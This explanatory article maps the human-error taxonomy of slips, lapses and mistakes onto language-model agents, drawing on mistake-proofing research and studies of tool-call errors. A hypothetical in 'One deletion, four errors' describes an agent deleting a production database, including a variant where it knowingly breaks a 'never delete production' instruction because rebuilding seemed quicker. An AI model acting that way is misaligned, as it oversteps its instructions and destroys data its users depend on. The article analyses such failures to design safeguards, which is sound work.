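# Slips, lapses and mistakes: the human error taxonomy applied to AI agents

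## What are slips, lapses and mistakes?

Slips, lapses and mistakes are three classes of human error in cognitive psychology. A slip is an action that differs from what the person intended, such as pressing the wrong key. A lapse is a failure of memory in carrying out a sound intention, such as skipping a step or forgetting an instruction. A mistake is an action that goes as intended but follows from a wrong intention or plan. The terms come mainly from the psychologists Donald Norman in the United States and James Reason in Britain, and safety specialists in aviation, nuclear power and medicine have since adopted them.

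The same question now arises for AI agents, which are language models that pursue a task by repeatedly choosing actions, carrying them out through software tools and reading the results. Agents edit files, run commands and administer databases, and some have destroyed data that their users wanted to keep. To prevent further losses, people need to know whether the agent failed to carry out its plan or carried out a plan that was wrong, because the two failures call for different safeguards.

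### Norman's theory of slips

Norman (1981), in *Categorization of Action Slips*, defined a slip as performing an action other than the one intended. He examined roughly 1,000 incidents, 200 from his own collection and the rest from Reason's studies, research on pilot error and official accident reports. He gave no percentages because observers choose what to write down. The collection is therefore good evidence that certain kinds of slip exist, but not of how common each one is.

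Norman wanted to explain how an intention turns into movement. His basic unit is the schema, an organised body of knowledge that can direct an action. The intention, such as "drive home", is the highest-level schema, which he calls the parent. Once active, it activates child schemas for parts of the job, such as steering, braking and following the route, and each child can have children of its own. An active schema takes control only when the situation matches its conditions well enough, which Norman calls triggering. A very active schema can be triggered by a poor match, while a weakly active one may not be triggered when it should be. Norman had to allow inexact matches because requiring exact ones would have made many of the slips he collected impossible.

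This arrangement saves effort because a person only has to form the intention to do a practised action, and the rest runs largely by itself. Norman and Shallice (1980) argued in *Attention to Action* that people need deliberate attention mainly when a sequence is new or badly learned, when the action is critical or dangerous, or when they have to plan. Errors can occur when a new intention overlaps with an old habit. Norman gives the example of a trip to the fish store, which is just off his usual route home. He has to set up one extra schema that will trigger at the turn-off. If that schema is not active enough when he reaches the turn, he follows the familiar route and arrives "home, fishless".

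Slips can enter this process at three points.

The first is the formation of the intention. Norman does not count most errors here as slips, including poor goals, bad decisions and faulty problem solving, but he keeps two cases. In a mode error, the person misjudges the situation and does what would have been right if their judgment had been correct. Someone in one of Reason's reports, for example, reached up to take off a pair of glasses but was not wearing any. In a description error, the intention specifies its object too loosely, and the person acts on a similar object instead. Someone in Norman's collection meant to toss a dirty shirt into the laundry basket but threw it into the toilet, which was in a different room.

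The second source is faulty activation. In a capture error, a frequent, well-practised sequence replaces a similar intended one. For example, a person who had recently played cards was counting pages at a copying machine and went from 10 to "Jack, Queen, King". Schemas can also lose activation too early, so that the person forgets the intention but continues the action. One of Norman's informants walked to the bedroom before sitting down to write, could not think why, and went back to the dining room. On noticing a pair of dirty glasses there, the informant remembered having gone to the bedroom for a handkerchief.

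Lastly, the right schema can be active but trigger at the wrong moment, or not at all. A runner who was counting steps decided to say "Good morning" to a woman ahead. She said it first, and the runner replied with the current count, "Thirty-three."

Norman acknowledges that these categories overlap. Most slips have several causes. A person who picked up a ringing office telephone and shouted "Come in" may have misjudged the situation, specified the response too loosely or fallen into a habit, and the report of the slip doesn't show which.

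### The editor that deleted everything

Mode errors got their name from computers. Early text editors had a text mode, in which the keys entered text, and a command mode, in which the same keys gave commands. Norman's most destructive example comes from an experimental editor of this kind. A user tries to insert the word "edit" into a manuscript while the editor is in command mode. Typing the word destroys the manuscript and then the means of undoing the damage.

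Norman does not name the editor, but the behaviour matches that of Bravo, an early word processor from the Xerox PARC laboratory, which a note in Communications of the ACM describes letter by letter. In Bravo's command state, "e" selected everything, "d" deleted it, "i" began an insertion and "t" was the text to insert, so typing the four letters replaced a large file with the letter "t". The user could undo the deletion after the second letter but not after the third. The remaining option was to take the original file, which was still unaltered, and replay every keystroke logged since the session began, except those four letters.

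The same note describes a programmer named Cohen, who had been entering text on a Univac computer for an hour or two. When he typed a line of exactly 80 characters, the terminal software added a line break just before his own. The editor treated the extra break as a request to leave text mode. His next line began with "about", and the editor interpreted "abo" as short for "abort" and discarded the file. An autosave feature would have recovered nearly all of his work after a crash, but it did not help here because an abort counted as a deliberate act by the user.

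Nobody's finger slipped in either story. Norman grants that in a mode error the person forms, specifies and executes the intention properly but misreads the situation. This is hard to reconcile with his definition of a slip as an unintended action. The typist intended every keystroke but not the deletion, so whether the action was "intended" depends on how one describes it. Looking only at the effect doesn't separate slips from mistakes, since nobody who makes a mistake intends the bad result either. Mode errors are therefore borderline cases, and other writers have classed them as mistakes. *Error*, a chapter from Sandia National Laboratories (*Error* (2013)), traces many mistakes to a wrong inference about the current context, followed by actions that would have suited the context the person assumed, which is what Norman calls a mode error.

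### Reason's taxonomy

Reason came to the subject through a slip of his own. *Error Messages* (Darby, 2014), a review of his last book on the subject, describes how he was making tea in the early 1970s when his cat began howling for food, and he spooned the cat food into the teapot. Making tea and feeding the cat were both habitual, and both involved putting something into a container.

James Reason later built a broader taxonomy than Norman's. His working definition of an error is a planned sequence of mental or physical activities that fails to achieve its goal for reasons other than chance. A pedestrian hit by falling space debris has not made an error, because chance caused the outcome. For the same reason, a golfer has not performed correctly when a bad shot bounces off a tree onto the green.

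Reason (2008), in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, sorts errors by first asking whether the person had a prior intention to act. If not, the movement was involuntary and no error took place. If so, the next question is whether the actions went as planned. If they did not, the person made a slip or a lapse. If they did but still missed the goal, the fault probably lies in the plan, and the error is a mistake. The questions reflect a sequence of mental stages. A person formulates a plan, stores the intention until the right time, executes it, and occasionally checks progress. Slips are failures of execution, lapses of storage and mistakes of planning. Planning failures can involve bad judgment in selecting an objective or in working out how to reach it, according to Reason's 1990 definition, which *Human Error Types* quotes.

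His medical examples show that similar errors can belong to different classes. A physician who writes 5 milligrams on a prescription instead of 0.5 makes a slip. A nurse who delivers a dose late has a lapse. When a patient with kidney disease needs an adjusted dose of an antibiotic, a physician who adjusts it with the wrong formula makes a rule-based mistake. A junior doctor who does not know that kidney disease calls for any adjustment makes a knowledge-based mistake.

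A rule-based mistake comes from applying a bad rule, or a good rule in a situation it does not fit. The technician who rewired a signal box before the Clapham rail disaster habitually applied a bad rule by bending old wires back and leaving them in place. A family doctor who diagnoses flu in a feverish child during a flu epidemic, and misses meningitis, applies a good rule to a case it does not cover. Reason adds a third form, the failure to apply a good rule at all. A knowledge-based mistake occurs when a person has no rule for a new situation and has to reason from incomplete or false beliefs.

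Violations are a separate category from slips, lapses and mistakes. A violation is a deliberate departure from a rule the actor knows, whether or not the actor means harm. Reason began to study violations after the 1986 explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant. Darby recounts that a slip had left the reactor running at too low a power, and that the operators went on with their test even though they could not raise the power to the level they wanted. *Performance Levels and Error Types* (2012), a set of King Saud University lecture slides on Reason's model, puts the power at under 10 per cent of maximum, when safety procedures forbade any operation below 20 per cent. The operators knew the rule but misunderstood the physics of the reactor, so a slip, a violation and a false belief all contributed to the disaster. Reason concluded that an explanation of violations had to include motives, social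 pressure and the quality of the rules as well as mental processing. People break rules to save time, for excitement, or because they cannot do the job while following them.

The severity of an outcome is a poor guide to the kind of error that caused it. In 1982 a bus driver in Wales drove a double-decker under a low railway bridge, on a route he normally drove in a single-decker, and six people died. "It was not in my mind that I was driving a double-decker bus," he told the inquest. Reason classifies this as a strong habit intrusion, his name for what Norman calls a capture error, and estimates that such errors make up about 40 per cent of absent-minded slips. He complains that managers, journalists and lawyers tend to assume that a terrible result must have been caused by an equally terrible blunder.

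### Rasmussen's levels and the generic error-modelling system

To explain why different errors occur at different times, Reason borrowed a framework of three performance levels from the Danish control engineer Jens Rasmussen. At the skill-based level, people carry out routines with little conscious control. At the rule-based level, they have noticed a problem and have a ready-made solution for it, such as a checklist. At the knowledge-based level, they have a problem but no ready-made solution. Slips and lapses occur at the skill-based level, and one kind of mistake occurs at each of the other two. *Human Error* (Reason, 1990) compares these errors point by point, and the table gives the main contrasts.

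| | Slips and lapses (skill-based) | Rule-based mistakes | Knowledge-based mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity | Routine action | Problem solving | Problem solving |
| Attention | On something other than the task | On the problem | On the problem |
| Control | Mainly automatic | Mainly automatic | Limited, conscious reasoning |
| Form of the error | Predictable: a strong habit in the wrong place | Predictable: a strong rule in the wrong place | Variable |
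| Frequency | Many in total, few per opportunity | Many in total, few per opportunity | Few in total, many per opportunity |
| Part played by change | The person does not call the change to mind in time | The person could expect such a change, but not when or how it would come | Nobody prepared for the change |

Reason then joined the levels into one process, the generic error-modelling system, or GEMS. It starts with routine action. Johnson, in *GEMS*, describes how the person makes occasional attentional checks during the routine, asking whether the actions are going according to plan and whether the plan will still achieve the outcome. Slips and lapses come from failures of this monitoring. Usually the person omits a check where the habitual path and the intended one divide, and follows the habitual one. Checking at the wrong moment can also cause errors. Someone who stops mid-routine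 to ask "where was I?" may wrongly conclude that a step is done and omit it, or that it is still to do and repeat it.

If a check reveals a problem, the person first tries to solve it with a rule. They infer the system's state from how the situation looks, then apply the remedy for that state. People much prefer this kind of pattern matching to working things out, and Johnson notes that they do so even when the available rule is wrong. If the remedy works, they return to routine action. If it fails, they look for another rule. They move to the knowledge-based level only when the rules keep failing. There they reason about the problem afresh, subject to the limits of conscious thought, including a small working memory, a bias towards confirming evidence, and overconfidence.

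The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant shows how the rule-based stage can go wrong. A relief valve stuck open, but the operators thought it was shut because the control panel showed only the signal they had sent to close it, not the valve's position. It stayed open for more than two hours, draining water from the reactor. Meanwhile, the water level rose in another vessel, the pressurizer. According to *Error*, the operators' training on naval submarines had taught them to fear a rising level there, so they switched off a safety system to keep the pressure down. The core overheated. Each step followed from what the operators believed, and they switched off the safety system as they intended, but their diagnosis was wrong.

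In GEMS, an error counts as a mistake only if whoever made it was aware of a problem. Reason's own sorting by intention is broader, because a plan can be wrong from the start even if nobody has noticed a problem. The two definitions differ little for a person who has just received an unfamiliar task, because the task is itself a problem to solve.

### Where Norman and Reason draw the lines differently

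Norman and Reason differ most clearly on forgetting. Norman classifies a forgotten intention as a slip caused by loss of activation. Reason puts it in a separate class, the lapse, because the failure is in storage and an observer may see only that an action is missing.

They also differ over misjudged situations. Norman classes mode errors as slips, even though they arise while the intention is forming, a stage that Reason would call planning. Reason puts such cases in more than one category. His 2008 chapter describes a train driver who sees a red signal as green because it has always been green at that spot, and classes this as a recognition failure, under slips and lapses. A doctor who takes meningitis for flu has also misread the situation, but Reason calls that a rule-based mistake. The difference seems to be whether the person misperceived a signal or drew a wrong conclusion from signals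 correctly perceived, a distinction that works for clear cases but much less well for those in between. The King Saud University slides list Three Mile Island as both a mistake, because the operators misjudged the state of the plant, and a slip, because they fell back on an interpretation that had often been right before.

The two schemes agree on what happened here and differ only in where they draw the line between categories, so no experiment could decide between them. In practice, it is safer to keep "mode error" as a separate label and record what the actor believed.

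### One deletion, four errors

An AI agent goes through a simpler cycle than a person does. Its language model takes text as input and produces more text. The input, called the context, contains the developer's instructions, the user's request and a record of the steps so far. The model has nothing else to work from except what training has built into it. At each step it usually writes a reasoning trace, which is text produced before an action and may not show what caused the action. It then writes a tool call, a structured request to a program, such as a database command together with the name of the database. Ordinary software executes the call and adds the result to the context, and the model runs again on the longer text. This repeats until the model writes a final answer instead of another call. When the history grows too long for the model's input limit, the software can replace it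 with a summary, a process called context compaction. Anything the summary leaves out is missing from the context at the next step.

Suppose a company keeps customer orders in a live production database and has a staging copy for tests. An engineer asks an agent to delete old test databases, "staging only". Later, the production database is gone, and the log shows a single successful delete command. If "intention" means the action and target that the agent's plan specifies, at least four different errors could have led to that command.

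The agent may have planned to delete "orders-staging" but typed "orders-prod" in the tool call. This would be a slip, because the action differs from the plan.

The agent may instead have forgotten the instruction. In that case, "staging only" appeared at the start of a long session, but a summary of the session left it out. The agent then worked through every database that looked old and unused, including production. It had started with the engineer's intention, which was sound, but lost part of it along the way. Reason would call this a lapse, and Norman would call it a slip.

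In the third version, the agent makes a mode error. It remembers the instruction and intends to obey it, but it thinks it is working on a test system when it is in production, because a settings file points to the live database instead of staging. The delete command would have been right on the test system, just as typing "edit" would have been right in text mode.

In the last version, the engineer asks the agent to repair the production database, which is rejecting new orders. The agent identifies the database correctly, decides to delete and rebuild it, and carries out that plan without error. This mistake is rule-based if the agent applied a remedy that works well on a developer's scratch copy, where nobody needs the contents, and knowledge-based if it reasoned from a false belief, such as that a backup from last night existed. A safeguard that compares the command with the plan would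 stop the first deletion but not this one, because here the command matches the plan. This is the main reason mistake-proofing (design features that prevent an error, reveal it at once or make it harmless) works better against slips than against mistakes.

The deletion would be a violation rather than an error if the engineer had written "never delete production" and the agent had that instruction in its context, considered it, and deleted the database anyway because a rebuild seemed quicker.

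## Why does mistake-proofing catch slips better than mistakes?

The engineer Shigeo Shingo turned mistake-proofing into a method while working on Toyota's production system, although individual mistake-proofing devices are much older. Grout (2007) wrote *Mistake-Proofing the Design of Health Care Processes* for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality to bring the method into hospitals. One of his examples is the 3.5-inch floppy disk, which has one angled corner and is not quite square, so it fits into the drive only one way round. A user who holds it upside down cannot push it in, so users need no training or warning.

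Some devices prevent the harm from an error rather than the error itself. In 1853 Elisha Otis rode an elevator above a crowd in New York and had an assistant cut the cable. His brake stopped the fall. Cables could still break, but the brake would keep the car from falling when they did.

### Grout's argument

Grout starts from Norman's distinction between forming an intention and executing it. A design feature has to be in place before the action happens, so designers can enforce the correct intention only if they know it in advance. The engineers who designed the disk drive could shape the slot because they knew which way the disk had to go. The book's opening chapter, *What Is Mistake-Proofing?*, concludes that Shingo's method is more effective on slips than on mistakes.

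Andrew Dillon, who translated Shingo's book into English, chose the word "mistake". Grout suggests in a footnote that if Dillon had read Norman first, people might now speak of "slip-proofing". Others in the field use "mistake" just as loosely. Chase and Stewart (2002), in *Mistake-Proofing*, define a mistake as the result of an activity that deviates from what was intended, which is close to Norman's definition of a slip.

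Chase and Stewart reach much the same conclusion by asking how anyone could check a decision. They find only two ways. One is to compare the decision with the correct answer, but in practice people often don't know that answer beforehand. The other is to compare the result with the outcome they wanted, but results can take a long time to appear, and many decisions are irreversible by then. Chase and Stewart therefore recommend simulators, which let the operators of a refinery or nuclear plant try out a decision before acting on the real system.

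This argument is based on how the devices work, not on counts of the slips and mistakes they have prevented. It is also incomplete, because a designer who cannot specify the right action may still be able to rule out some wrong ones. For example, Otis could design a brake to stop an elevator from falling without knowing which floor the passengers wanted.

### Norman's rules for designers

Norman had already drawn design advice from his collection of errors. His *Design rules based on analyses of human error* (1983) deals only with slips. O'Reilly's *Well-known User-Interface Design Rules* lists Norman's inferences, most of which address a particular kind of slip.

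The remedy for mode errors is better feedback that always shows the user what state the system is in. The typist who destroyed a manuscript by typing "edit" needed to see that the keys were giving commands. The remedy for description errors is to arrange the system so that people do not confuse similar objects. Carmakers do this when they separate the openings for oil, coolant and brake fluid and give them different shapes. Command sequences that do not overlap help prevent capture errors, and reminders help with forgotten intentions. Norman also advises consistency and, since people will err anyway, wants systems that are insensitive to their errors.

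Most of these rules help users carry out a sound intention. They do little for a user who has decided to delete the wrong file, since clear feedback and a distinctive command make that deletion easier too. Feedback is a partial exception, because showing the system's true state can correct a false belief before the user plans around it, which can prevent some mistakes as well as mode errors. Insensitivity to error is a fuller exception. An undo command restores the file whether the user deleted it by a slip or on purpose, if the system still has a copy.

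### Asking "are you sure?"

Many programs ask for confirmation before they destroy something. Norman's *The Design of Everyday Things* (2013) explains that this often fails because the question comes just after the user has asked for the operation, when they are usually certain they want it.

Norman compares two ways of closing the wrong window. In the first, he means to type a capital W but holds the command key instead of shift, and Command-W is the shortcut for closing a window. He expects a letter and gets a dialog box. The surprise alerts him to the slip, and he cancels. In the second, he wants to close a file of temporary notes without saving it. He is looking at the notes, but a different window is still active. When he gives the command, the dialog box appears as he expected, so he doesn't read it. He chooses not to save and loses the work in the other window.

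So the question works when it contradicts what the user expects. In the second case, the user expects the question, and the answer repeats the decision that was already wrong. Norman calls the command a memory-lapse slip, because he forgot which window was active, and his failure to read the dialog box a mistake. The command also resembles a mode error, since closing the window would have been right if the notes had been active.

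Confirmation can also fail to catch slips. UXmatters' *Designing with the Mind in Mind* (2020) describes a person who clicks the close button on a document after an hour of editing, sees a box asking whether to close without saving, and clicks "Yes" without thinking because the answer has become part of the habit. The same text treats Hawaii's false missile alert of 2018, which a single employee could both issue and confirm, as a mistake. If someone has already decided to send an alert, their second click is weak evidence that the alert is right.

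Norman proposes making the object of the command more prominent and making the operation reversible. For example, a program could secretly keep the contents of a file that the user chose not to save and offer them back the next time. His window examples come from his own experience, and he does not report how often confirmation works, but there are some figures from hospital research.

### The wrong-patient trial

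Clinicians who order drugs and tests by computer sometimes place an order in the wrong patient's record. In *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013) first looked for a way to count these errors. They searched the ordering system for orders that a clinician withdrew within ten minutes of placing them and then, within the next ten minutes, placed for a different patient, a pattern described in Columbia University's *Our Impact*. The team telephoned the clinicians about 223 such events and found that 170 (76.2 per cent) were wrong-patient orders. Using this measure, the team estimated that clinicians in four hospitals had placed 5,246 orders on the wrong patient in 2009, about 58 in every 100,000. Voluntary reports had suggested about nine a year in an average hospital.

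The team then ran a randomised trial from December 2010 to June 2011, with 4,028 clinicians and 901,776 ordering sessions. One group worked as before. A second group saw the patient's name, gender and age when they opened the order screen and had to click once to verify them. For a third group, the software blocked the order screen until the clinician typed the patient's initials, gender and age.

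The prompt reduced the odds of a withdrawn and re-placed order by 16 per cent (odds ratio 0.84, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.72 to 0.98), and re-entry reduced them by 40 per cent (0.60, interval 0.50 to 0.71). Re-entry probably worked better because a clinician can click without thinking about the patient, but has to recall the patient or read the screen to type the initials. Most of the errors still occurred with either method. A 40 per cent reduction from the 2009 rate would leave about 35 wrong-patient orders in every 100,000.

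In later work, an emergency department that introduced re-entry recorded 35 per cent fewer near misses during an eight-week project, according to *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* (2016), which also cites a short-term reduction of 30 per cent elsewhere. Other studies support Norman's advice to make the object prominent. *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record* examined 2,558,746 orders for 71,851 patients and found fewer wrong-patient errors where the record displayed the patient's photograph, which required no extra step from the clinician. *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events* (Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues, 2024) found 40 per cent lower odds of such errors with photographs in a children's hospital system. Neither photograph study was randomised, so patients with photographs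 may have differed from the rest in ways the analysis missed.

These results support only half of Grout's claim. They show that a device can reduce errors of execution when the system already has the right answer, which here is the identity of the patient whose record is open. Some of the errors were probably closer to mode errors than to pure slips, because a clinician can click as intended while believing that the open record belongs to someone else. Re-entry can also expose that false belief.

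The trial did not test whether such devices do worse against mistakes. Neither check looks at the treatment, so a doctor who has wrongly diagnosed flu can enter the right child's initials and order the wrong medicine. The measure would miss this error too, because it counts only orders that clinicians withdrew after noticing a problem, and a doctor who still believes the diagnosis has no reason to withdraw the order. Adelman's group has continued to develop the method, and *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors* (Spector, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) addresses order errors in general. Any measure built on withdrawn orders will still be biased towards errors that people recognise quickly.

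### Grout's later, wider claim

Grout has since extended the method beyond slips. He presented the newer version in a webinar, which Lean Blog's *Embracing Poka Yoke* (2024) announced for 17 January 2024. In it, he used the three performance levels that Reason took from Rasmussen. In his slides, published by the software company KaiNexus, he calls mistake-proofing "ideal" for skill-based errors and says it "may work well" for rule-based errors in combination with other strategies. For knowledge-based errors, he advises "Don't use mistake-proofing". KaiNexus says in its write-up that the method works very well for both skill-based and rule-based errors, but the slides are the better guide to Grout's position.

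Grout's example of a knowledge-based problem is a driver who has waited several minutes at a red light that never changes and has to weigh other routes, the risk of crossing and the chance of a fine. He says that if nobody knows the correct answer in advance, mistake-proofing is probably impossible.

The extension to rule-based errors fits his original argument better than it first appears. Chase and Stewart describe a driver whose engine turns over but will not start. The driver pumps the accelerator, following a rule that has worked before, but the engine already has too much fuel and pumping makes things worse. This is a mistake rather than a slip because the driver acted as planned. An engineer who foresees the situation could still build a control that cuts off the fuel. Mistake-proofing depends on whether the designer knows the right action, and the designer can know it when the driver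 does not. Slips and mistakes differ in what went wrong in the person's mind, so the line between them need not match the line between errors that mistake-proofing can and cannot catch.

### What a dose limit can catch

The same reasoning applies to some knowledge-based mistakes, so Grout's advice against using the method on this kind of mistake is too broad. Suppose a hospital's ordering software rejects any dose above the safe maximum for the patient's weight and kidney function. It can do this without a diagnosis or information about which treatment would be best.

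In Reason's medical examples, such a limit would stop the slip of a physician who writes 5 milligrams instead of 0.5, as long as the maximum is below 5. It could also stop a rule-based mistake, in which a physician uses the wrong formula to adjust an antibiotic for kidney disease, and a knowledge-based mistake, in which a junior doctor does not know that the dose needs adjusting. One limit can catch all three errors because somebody has already worked out the safe range, including for the problem that was new to the junior doctor.

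The limit would not help the child whose meningitis the family doctor mistook for flu, since a dose of flu medicine can be safe but useless against meningitis. It would also miss a physician's slip in writing 0.6 milligrams instead of 0.5 if both doses are within the range.

Norman calls controls of this kind sensibility checks. He reports that infusion pumps and X-ray machines have delivered fatal overdoses because their design allowed extreme settings, and he thinks even simple checks would have prevented them. Banks could also use such checks. There are roughly 1,000 Korean won to the dollar, so a customer who types an amount in won into the dollar field may send a million dollars instead of a thousand. The bank's software can compare the sum with the customer's usual transfers, even though it has no way to check what the customer owes. Chase and Stewart found printers using a similar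 approach to quality. The printers set a maximum variation in colour and measured that, because no sensor can judge whether a page looks good.

A limit's effectiveness depends on how the system responds when someone exceeds it. Grout ranks the possible responses, from physical or electronic controls that make the wrong action impossible, through stopping the process, to warnings and sensory alerts that let the process continue. He prefers devices that rely least on the user's attention and discretion. This matters more for mistakes than for slips, because a warning leaves the decision to the person whose judgement is at fault.

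*Physician Order Entry Or Nurse Order Entry?* describes a prescribing system in an Iranian hospital. In one period of the study, resident physicians typed their prescriptions into a computer, and a nurse checked each one for typing errors and wrong choices from the drug menus. The software had dose information only for antibiotics and anticonvulsants. It warned the physician about wrong doses of those drugs, and the designers relied on the nurse to point out obvious dosing errors for the others. Physicians could ignore a warning, but it reappeared each time they renewed the order with the same wrong dose. The design roughly separates errors of execution from errors of judgement, but it uses different checks for them, so it cannot be used to compare how well a single device works against each. A dose warning can also catch either kind, since a physician may mistype a dose or choose the wrong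 one.

Blocking can also stop a correct order, because a few patients may need a dose outside the usual range. If the hospital lets physicians override the limit for them, a physician who is wrong but certain can use the same override.

The designer of a mistake-proofing device does not need to know the whole of the correct action, only a condition that every acceptable action must satisfy and that the system can check. The more closely that condition describes the right action, the more errors the device catches. A floppy disk fits its drive in only one orientation, but a check on prescriptions may allow hundreds of drugs and doses, most of them wrong for the patient. Slips are easier to catch because they tend to happen in routine work, where designers can often describe the right action almost completely. For plans, designers may be able to set only outer limits, so a bad plan that stays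 within those limits will pass.

The loss of the Soviet probe Phobos 1 in 1988 shows that a designer can sometimes guard against an error without knowing what the user intended. A ground controller left one letter out of a series of commands, which set off a test sequence meant only for checks before launch. The probe began to tumble and never recovered. Norman blames the command language for letting so small an error do so much damage. A lock on the test sequence after launch would have prevented the loss, whichever command the controller meant to send. It would also have stopped a controller who ran the test on purpose, convinced that it was safe in flight.

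## What would a slip or a lapse be in a language-model agent?

When a person presses the wrong key, a finger has failed to carry out an intention. A language model produces both its plan and its tool calls in the same way, one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one. One could therefore object that a model has no separate stage of execution that could fail, so every wrong call is a wrong decision.

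The objection describes the mechanism correctly, but a slip requires only a plan and an action that can differ, not a separate part that carries out the plan. In language models, the plan and the action do differ. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) used a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to predict whether a question called for a tool. Models sometimes answered without the tool even when the probe strongly indicated that they needed it. Random sampling cannot explain this, because the software always chose the most probable token. However, a probe shows only that the information was present in the model, not that the model intended to use the tool.

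*From Knowing to Acting* (2026) gave models tasks that always required a tool, then compared whether they judged that they needed one with whether they used one. In the standard version of Qwen3-235B, recognising the need but not using a tool was 42.58 percentage points more common than using a tool after judging it unnecessary. In the version that reasons in writing first, the difference was 1.96 points. Written reasoning seems to help a model act on a correct judgement, so slips of this kind should be rarer in current reasoning models than in older models.

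### A working definition

For an agent, a slip is a tool call that departs from the plan the agent has stated or otherwise shown. Suppose an agent lists the contents of "orders-staging", checks that nobody uses them and then deletes "orders-prod". Even if it never wrote down a plan, its earlier steps show that it was about to delete "orders-staging", so the deletion is a slip. A lapse is the loss of an instruction or an intermediate result that the agent had been given.

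Engineers who diagnose failed agents have arrived at similar categories without starting from psychology. In *Diagnosing with Insights*, Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026) sort failures into ten types. Their "action mismatch", an action that contradicts the agent's reasoning, is close to a slip, but they also check whether the action advances the task, so an agent that faithfully executes a bad plan could fail their test. Two other types correspond to forms of lapse. In a "context miss", the agent overlooks information still in its history. In "insufficient context", the information is missing from the model's input.

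Mode errors are a borderline case for agents, as they were for people. *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) gave one model two roles, a planner that set sub-goals and an actor that carried them out. When both roles worked from screenshots, they disagreed about the current state of the task 26.5 per cent of the time for Opus-5 and 41.6 per cent for GPT-5.6-sol. With the state written out as text, the rates fell to 9.6 and 2.5 per cent. The two roles also disagreed with each other more than either disagreed with itself across repeated samples. An actor that misreads the situation but follows its sub-goal faithfully has not slipped under the definition above, and "mode error" describes the failure better.

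### Unlucky draws and near ties

The most literal candidate for a slip is a wrong token picked by chance. The software running the model usually picks each token at random, favouring the more probable ones, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks a less probable one. At temperature zero, it always picks the most probable token. At higher settings, an agent whose plan names "orders-staging" could occasionally write "prod" instead.

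The available evidence suggests that random sampling plays a small part in slips. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Copying Is Hard*, asked models to reproduce contract clauses, scientific passages, code and random keys exactly as they appeared in the input. At temperature zero, the small open model Qwen3-8B copied 77.24 per cent of the scientific passages without error. At 0.7 it copied between 75.86 and 76.55 per cent, and its results on contracts and code also barely changed. Most of the errors therefore came from the token the model rated most probable. Both sampling methods in the test discarded the least probable tokens before drawing, so the result does not cover systems that keep them.

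The errors clustered where two tokens were nearly tied. In one random key, the source had "IPv" and the model wrote "Ipv", with every surrounding token correct. The right token scored just below its competitor, whereas correctly copied tokens usually scored well above the alternatives. This has the same form as Norman's account, in which a schema that is not active enough loses to a stronger neighbour. It is the clearest case of an agent slip among these mechanisms because the instruction to copy leaves no doubt about what the output should have been.

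### Copying a long identifier

Agents often copy identifiers from tool results. When a tool returns the identifier of a file, a server or a customer record, the agent has to write it out token by token in the next call.

Strong models copy random strings well. DeepSeek-V4-Pro reproduced 99.2 per cent of the random keys in the test by Zhang and colleagues, while three small models managed between 43 and 67 per cent. *Copying Under Repetition* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also found that frontier models copy random text almost flawlessly, but that the same models often fail on long runs of a repeated letter, either stopping early or continuing far too long. *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load* (2026) cites a test in which Qwen3.5, asked to copy 300 identical characters, produced 79,984 in one case and 224 in another. Most identifiers look more like random text than like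 a run of one letter.

Even a very low error rate adds up, as an illustrative calculation shows. Suppose a model gets each character wrong with probability 0.0001, independently of the others, and each call contains one identifier of 36 characters, a common length. The chance of at least one wrong character in a call is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^36 ≈ 0.0036, or about 0.36 per cent.

Over 1,000 calls, the model writes 36,000 characters, and the chance of at least one miscopied identifier is

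1 − (1 − 0.0001)^36,000 ≈ 0.97, or about 97 per cent.

The rate is assumed, not measured. If it were ten times lower, the chance over 1,000 calls would be about 30 per cent. Real errors are also not independent. They cluster at near ties, so some identifiers are much riskier than others.

The effect of a miscopied identifier depends on how identifiers are built. If they are long and random, a wrong character almost always produces one that matches nothing, and the call fails harmlessly. Readable names are more dangerous, because a model that writes "orders-prod" instead of "orders-staging" produces a valid call to the wrong resource.

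### Malformed and swapped arguments

A tool call can also go wrong in its form. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers on agent failures, describes a scheme with seven recurring tool-use errors, including wrong argument values, names and types, invented function names and invalid formats. The scheme groups errors by what the call looked like, so it mixes slips with mistakes. The review also cites a study in which models made up plausible values when a user's request left out a required one, which is not a departure from a plan.

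Some apparent slips happen after the model has finished writing. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, examined 47,828 shell calls from the working sessions of six developers on Windows. Of these, 426 failed because the receiving program could not parse the command. The model wrote 84 of those commands incorrectly. In 306, the model's text was valid, but the software carrying it to the program altered it, for example by cutting a long command short. The other 36 failed in another program that the command called.

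By that count, the models wrote an unparseable command in fewer than 0.2 per cent of calls. When the software merged pairs of backslashes, the wrong action ran with no reported error in about four cases out of five. The problem depends heavily on the system. On Linux, commands that the software passed to the shell as a single argument arrived unchanged in every call that Yang and colleagues checked.

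*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) traced another set of malformed calls to the server running the model gpt-oss-120b. The server left a stray control marker attached to the tool's name, and the agent software rejected the call. Once the software retried these calls, the model's success rate rose from 42 to 64.64 per cent. Anyone who read only the failed calls would have blamed a large share of the failures on carelessness by the model.

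Swapped arguments are harder to count. A parser accepts a copy command with the source and destination reversed because the command is well formed, but running it may overwrite the file the agent meant to keep. Neither the seven error types nor the parse errors distinguish these swaps from other wrong values.

### When a familiar pattern takes over

Norman's capture errors come from well-practised sequences. The equivalent in a language model is a sequence that was far more common than others in its training text.

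*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy et al., 2023) describes the effect. GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51 per cent of the time when the answer was a probable sequence of words and 13 per cent of the time when it was improbable, although the decoding rule was no harder.

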